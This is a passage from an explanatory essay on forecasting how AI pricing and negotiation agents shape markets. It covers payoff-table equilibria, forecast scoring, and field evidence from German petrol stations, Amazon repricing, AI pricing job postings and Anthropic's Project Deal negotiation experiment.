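The most serious problem is that an equilibrium covers only the candidates on the list, and a missing agent could overturn it. In the worked example, adding firm-but-fair overturned the first equilibrium. An equilibrium at the edge of the range tested is a warning sign. In another auction example, Wellman and colleagues let three bidders offer 30%, 50% or 70% of an item's value to them. In the only equilibrium, all three offer 30% and earn 51.5. In a simulation, a bidder who switched to 40% earned 50.5, so the equilibrium held. But the example includes no bid below 30%, and a lower bid might do better.

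A forecaster can't test every possible prompt, so the order in which they add candidates matters. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, by Wang, Ma and Wellman, compares ways of choosing candidates to get an effective table from as few additions as possible. For deployed agents, a sensible start is to add whatever a competitor could easily buy or write, such as the newest models and a few blunt prompts.

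The table also grows quickly. Ten models with four prompts each make 40 candidates. If two firms have the same role, there are 820 pairings to simulate. With four sellers in one market, there are 123,410 combinations. Checking a particular forecast takes far less work than filling in the table, though finding the right forecast to check is harder. To test whether all four sellers will use a given agent, the forecaster needs to simulate one market in which they all do and 39 in which a single seller has switched to another candidate.

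Another shortcut is to treat a market with 12 sellers as a game between four players who control three sellers each. This is risky for pricing, because a player who deviates changes three sellers' agents at once. A seller that undercuts alone usually gains more than each of three sellers that undercut together, so the shortcut can make high prices look more stable than they are.

A payoff table can also have several equilibria. In the auction with bids of 30% and 70%, Wellman and colleagues call the mixture the only symmetric equilibrium, but by their own figures there are two others: both bidders always offer 30% and earn 5.50, or both always offer 70% and earn 2.66. Under replicator dynamics, the population converges on 30% if more than 35% of bidders start with that bid, and on 70% if fewer do. To predict which equilibrium will result, the forecaster therefore needs data on which agents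 principals use now.

The equilibrium also depends on whether the same firms keep meeting. With only two firms, one using tough and the other soft is an equilibrium of the worked example, even when firm-but-fair is available. The tough firm earns 8 and can't earn more by switching. The soft firm earns 3 and would earn the same with firm-but-fair. If firm-but-fair earned even slightly more than 3 against tough, the soft firm would switch to it, and this would no longer be an equilibrium.

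Finally, principals may not choose agents by payoff. A firm may stay with a vendor because it has already connected its software to the vendor's, or avoid an agent with high average profits because a rare loss or a lie could lead to a lawsuit. The forecaster can add some of these costs to the payoffs, but not the effect of habit or of managers who never compare results.

The table is useful even then, because the forecaster can combine it with data on which agents firms use now. Suppose tough and soft are the only agents available, and 80% of firms use soft. The average payoff is 5.0, above the 3.8 expected in equilibrium. Tough agents earn 6.6 and soft ones 4.6, so firms that compare results have a reason to switch to tough. 5.0 is the better forecast for next month. The average should then fall towards 3.8, but only if enough firms compare results and nobody introduces a better agent first.

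## Testing a forecast against real markets

Suppose someone forecasts that firms will earn 5.0 per negotiation next month, and less as more of them switch to tough agents. The forecast is easy to check if they wrote it down before the month began. Few forecasts about AI agents have been tested this way. Most field evidence is about older pricing software, and the best-documented market in which language models traded real goods was an experiment among colleagues.

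### What a fair test needs

The forecaster has to fix the forecast before seeing any results. This includes specifying which agents and markets it covers, and how and when to measure the outcome. Otherwise it is too easy to find a match afterwards, because the folk theorem is consistent with almost any price, and a simulation run under a dozen conditions will usually produce at least one result that resembles what happened.

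The forecast also needs a range or a probability. "Prices will probably rise" would be correct whether prices rose by 1% or 40%. A single figure such as $1.68 will nearly always be a little wrong, and it doesn't show how large an error the forecaster expected.

The test must use outcomes from deployed agents whose principals gain or lose by the results, since a second sandbox experiment can only show that the first one's results were repeatable. If the forecast is about the effect of adopting agents, the test also needs similar markets where nobody adopts them, because changes in costs or demand could otherwise be mistaken for that effect.

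Finally, a forecaster should compare the forecast with predictions from the equilibrium, a behavioural model, a simulation, and the assumption that nothing will change. "No change" is often hard to beat, because most prices next month will be close to this month's. The forecaster should leave out any simulation that has failed its checks. Zhu and Chang treat "invalid" and "inconclusive" as results in their own right, and a forecaster who gets either can use a simpler method instead.

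### A scoring example with invented numbers

Suppose two sellers of the same product in each of five towns are about to hand their pricing to LLM agents. The price is $1.55 everywhere. Four forecasters each use one method and give a single range for all five towns, which should contain each town's price six months later with 80% probability. The prices turn out to be $1.52, $1.64, $1.68, $1.73 and $1.81.

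A standard score for such ranges adds the width of the range to a penalty of ten times the distance by which the price missed it. Lower scores are better. These are the averages over the five towns:

| Forecast | 80% range | Towns outside the range | Width | Penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Simulation** | $1.60 to $1.85 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| **Behavioural model** | $1.58 to $1.74 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
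| **Equilibrium** | $1.47 to $1.92 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| **No change** | $1.50 to $1.60 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.02 |

The factor of ten makes honesty the best policy. Raising the top of the range by a cent costs 0.01 for certain and saves 0.10 if the price ends up above it. That is worthwhile only if the chance of a price above the range is more than 10%. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range leaves 10% at each end, which is what an 80% range should do. (For a 90% range, the factor is 20.)

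"No change" clearly scored worst, but the other three are practically tied. If the lowest price had been $1.49 instead of $1.52, the equilibrium range would have scored best, with 0.45 against 0.47 for the simulation and 0.48 for the behavioural model. Five towns are too few to rank the methods. The theory also doesn't give the probability of each price in its range, so the analyst had to add the 80%.

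A range is a poor summary if prices tend to end up either high or low, as they do in some simulated markets. The forecaster can instead state the probability of a high price and score it with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the price is high and 0 if it is not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the price is high and 0.49 if it is low. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than that has added nothing.

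### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute, and drivers and competitors can see the prices online. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened when pricing software became widely available in 2017. According to an earlier draft, the data cover 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

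Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. They looked for abrupt changes in measures of a station's pricing, such as the number of price changes per day or the speed of its reaction to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures showed their sharpest break within the same four weeks. Most of the breaks came in mid-2017, as expected if they reflect the new software.

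Stations also chose for themselves to adopt, perhaps because their local market was already changing. To address this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This assumes that a brand's headquarters supports new technology for reasons unrelated to any one station. The estimate would still be wrong if headquarters made some other change to its pricing policy at the same time.

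According to two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023), adopting the software raised a station's margin (the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price) by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted it than where none had. Margins did not rise where only some had adopted it, or at stations without a local competitor. The lack of a gain for local monopolists suggests that the software weakened competition, since they should also have profited if it had only predicted demand better.

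The pattern is more reliable than the percentages. A 2020 draft by Assad and her co-authors put the increase at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted, and the 2021 draft put it at 38%. Both drafts put it at 9% for the average adopter. The share of stations classed as adopters fell from about 30% in the 2021 draft to about 20% in the accepted version, after the researchers changed how they detected adoption.

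These systems were not language models. Vendors advertised machine learning and neural networks but revealed little else. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the software learned by trial and error, as Q-learning does, or whether rival stations used the same product.

Equilibrium analysis would have had trouble predicting the increase. Stations that see each other's prices within minutes and reprice every day are patient enough to sustain high prices with or without software, so the usual threshold does not explain a change in 2017. Simulations with Q-learning correctly predict an increase, since two algorithms trained together reach high prices. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, and Assad and colleagues took this as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude. But Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed 850,000 rounds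 on average, which would take more than a year and a half even at one price change per minute. If the stations' software did learn, it must have learned faster or from older data.

The simulations and the first German estimates both appeared in 2020, three years after the software spread, so the forecast was not fixed in advance. The rule that prices rise only if all rivals adopt the software also may not hold elsewhere. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some of them had faster pricing technology.

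### Repricing on Amazon

On Amazon, many sellers offer the same product, and the cheapest offer usually gets the most prominent place, so equilibrium analysis predicts prices near cost. Sellers use repricing tools that follow simple rules and are not language models. An undercutting rule sets a price just below the cheapest competitor's, down to a floor the seller chooses. A resetting rule does the same but regularly jumps back to a high price, which the seller hopes competitors will follow.

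Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* estimates the effects of both from changes around the time sellers adopted them. Sellers who adopted a repricing tool cut their prices by 16.9%, and the market price fell by 9.7%. When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%. If both changes happened to the same product, one after the other, its price would end up about where it started (0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006). This is only a rough guide, because the two estimates come from different sets of products.

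A forecaster who extrapolated from the first effect would have expected pricing software to keep lowering prices. Resetting was still rare in the data, but Musolff warns that it could spread and raise prices considerably.

The prices move in cycles, falling in small steps and then jumping back up. In a classic equilibrium model of such cycles, sellers choose each price as they go. A model in which sellers instead choose a rule that sets their prices fits the data better. That model is much like an empirical game, and its better fit suggests that an analyst should define the game by the choices the software gives its users.

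In the better-fitting model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and 20 − p customers buy it at a price of p dollars, so the monopoly price is $10. A cycle that starts at $16 and falls by a dollar at a time to $4 also averages $10. But the sellers' total profit averages $86, compared with $100 under a monopoly, and customers pay $8.60 on average because more of them buy when the price is low. A forecast that the average price will be $10 would therefore be correct if each price in the cycle is counted equally, but 16% too high if prices are weighted by the number of customers who pay them.

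### AI pricing and markups across the economy

Petrol and online retail are unusual because their prices are public. In other markets, it is hard even to find out which firms use AI. The Kansas City Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, points out that firms do not publicly report it.

In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) used job advertisements instead. They counted a posting as an AI pricing job if it asked for AI skills and contained the word "pricing". The share of such jobs among all US pricing jobs rose from 0.12% in 2010 to 1.34% in early 2024. The researchers then matched the postings to the accounts of 4,695 listed firms.

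Between 2010 and 2023, a firm's markup (sales divided by the cost of goods sold) grew by about 0.26% more for each percentage-point rise in the share of its pricing job postings that were for AI jobs. A five-point rise would go with a markup of about 1.52 instead of 1.50. The link was statistically clear only among medium-sized firms, and it is only a correlation. The estimate controls for size, productivity and research spending, but a well-run firm might both hire AI specialists and raise its margins for other reasons.

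Even if AI did raise these markups, the cause need not be collusion. Adams and colleagues explain the link with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. Their measure also excludes firms that buy pricing software from a vendor, which would include many sellers like those on Amazon.

The list of AI skills is mostly older methods such as machine learning and image recognition, and the postings do not show whether a firm used language models. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that pricing by language models was too recent to have produced public data at scale. For now, the field evidence on prices supports forecasts about LLM agents only by analogy.

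### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports the only field experiment on negotiation with language models on both sides. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. Each person's answers went into a prompt for their agent. For a week, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without asking the employees for approval.

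The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one of the four runs, an all-Opus one, was real, and the employees did not know which until they had answered a survey. In that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

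Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Those differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one example, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the price gaps may be overestimated if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

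An equilibrium forecast would have put both gaps at zero, because the two models had the same goods to trade and the same instructions. A forecast based on laboratory negotiations would have got the direction right, because more capable models got better terms there too. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiments, the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's, but the two gaps here are too similar and too uncertain to confirm or contradict that.

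The evidence for the gaps between models comes entirely from the two mixed runs, whose deals nobody carried out. The goods and the principals' wishes were real, but the comparison is closer to a very good simulation than to a market.

People barely noticed which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. A forecast that principals will switch to whichever agent earns more assumes that they can tell which one does, and these principals mostly couldn't.

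### Did aggressive instructions matter?

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Anthropic found that these instructions had no significant effect. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. Buyers who did the same paid $0.56 more than other buyers.

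This seems to conflict with laboratory results. Small changes in a prompt moved prices in Fish and colleagues' market, and the entries in the MIT competition performed very differently even though they all ran on the same model. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected their agents' results.

Project Deal was too small to show whether telling an agent to bargain aggressively changes the outcome. The reported uncertainty implies a 95% range in which aggressive buyers paid from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more per item, so the data can't rule out that the instruction saved a buyer as much as the stronger model did. For sellers, the effect on the chance of a sale could be anywhere from about −8 to +18 percentage points. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but only the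 model's effect is clear from the data.

The instructions also differed, because entrants in the MIT competition wrote and tested whole prompts, while Project Deal's participants expressed a preference in an interview of less than ten minutes. Project Deal's participants chose their agents' negotiating style themselves, so those who asked for aggression may have differed from the others in what they owned or how much they wanted to sell it.

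"Aggressive" can also mean several things. In 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models, Bergemann and colleagues found that the most successful model opened far from its limit and then made well-judged concessions, which got it the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. The models bargained differently without being told to. An agent told to "negotiate hard" may open just as far from its limit but not make the concessions.

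The volunteers' market was a limited test. The volunteers worked for Anthropic, which made all the agents. They chose to take part and would see each other again at work. The stakes were small, and no one had a business to protect. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, so the results are little help in predicting what happens when a firm tries to manipulate other people's agents or deals with the same suppliers for years.

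### A test that is still missing

Project Deal also shows how a proper test might work. Its three other runs could have served as a simulation of the real one. The four runs produced 782 deals in total, so the other three averaged 199, and a forecast of 199 for the real run would have been 7% too high. But nobody made that forecast beforehand, and all four runs used the same people's prompts in the same week. The small error shows that such a market is repeatable, but it doesn't show that a sandbox with invented participants would have predicted the real run.

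*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates 30 days of trading in a second-hand market among 100 agents, each with a personality and a trading history written by a language model. Researchers can then switch 20 of the agents to a different model and leave the other 80 unchanged. The natural next step would be to publish the simulation's predictions for a real market like Anthropic's before that market opens.

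A limited search found no 2026 study that committed to a sandbox forecast before checking it against live LLM agents. The closest match was *MAS4BE* (2026), which uses language models to help simulate about 20,000 merchants so that a company's representatives can decide whom to contact. In a field pilot, the full system did 0.54 percentage points better than the same system without the simulation, a statistically significant difference. This is evidence that a sandbox can improve decisions, but the pilot tested predictions about merchants, not about AI agents that set prices or negotiate.

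A company that negotiates with thousands of suppliers could run the missing test fairly easily. It would simulate two agents, record the difference in discounts it expects, and assign the agents to suppliers at random. If discounts vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, about 250 negotiations per agent would be enough to detect a difference of 1 point. Prices are harder to test, because each local market counts as only one observation.

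### Why a good forecast can expire

Even a forecast that passes such a test may not stay accurate for long, because vendors replace their models quickly. When Anthropic published Project Deal in April 2026, four months after the trades, it already described Opus 4.5 as its "then-frontier" model. In simulated pricing markets, replacing the model behind two of four sellers changed the price level or stopped prices from settling.

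A forecast can account for the chance that sellers will replace their agents. Suppose simulations give an 80% chance of high prices with the present agents and a 40% chance with their likely successors, and there is a 30% chance that the sellers will switch during the forecast period. The combined forecast is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, or 68%. The 40% is the least reliable of these figures, because the successors may not exist yet and so can't be tested directly.

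Principals also rewrite their prompts, and one new sentence about patience or risk can change an agent's prices. They are most likely to rewrite a prompt when they are unhappy with the results. If they can't tell that they are getting poor terms, as in Project Deal, they may keep a bad prompt for a long time, and a forecast that assumes that prompt may stay accurate while they do.

Rivals respond too. On Amazon, undercutting worked well against sellers who rarely changed their prices but much worse once competitors had the same tool, so vendors developed resetting. In Germany, an evaluation six months after both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing would probably have found no effect on margins. A forecast should therefore include its time horizon and the number of competitors assumed to have adopted agents by then.

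A forecast can also state the conditions under which it lapses, such as any seller changing its model. The forecaster has to list these conditions in advance and report how many forecasts lapsed. Otherwise, the forecaster could excuse any wrong forecast by saying it had lapsed.

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. An equilibrium forecast has some protection against this because, if every player believes it, none gains by doing something else. A simulation may reveal a habit that others can exploit. If a published simulation shows that a model rarely reacts when a rival undercuts it, rivals have a reason to undercut it, and its principal has a reason to change the prompt. A large deviation gain in a simulated outcome therefore suggests that the forecast may stop being accurate once it is published.

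People outside the game react to a published forecast too, and their reactions can make it wrong even when it describes an equilibrium. In another invented example, the price is $1.50 and would rise to $1.80 if nobody reacted to the forecast. A published forecast of a price rise attracts the competition authority, and every 10 cents of predicted increase lowers the eventual price by 5 cents. Publishing $1.80 would then lead to a price of $1.65, and the forecast would look wrong although the analysis behind it was right. A forecast of $1.70 would come true, because a predicted rise of 20 cents takes 10 cents off the $1.80. To find that figure, the forecaster needs an estimate of how strongly the authority will react, which neither the payoff table nor a sandbox containing only sellers can provide.
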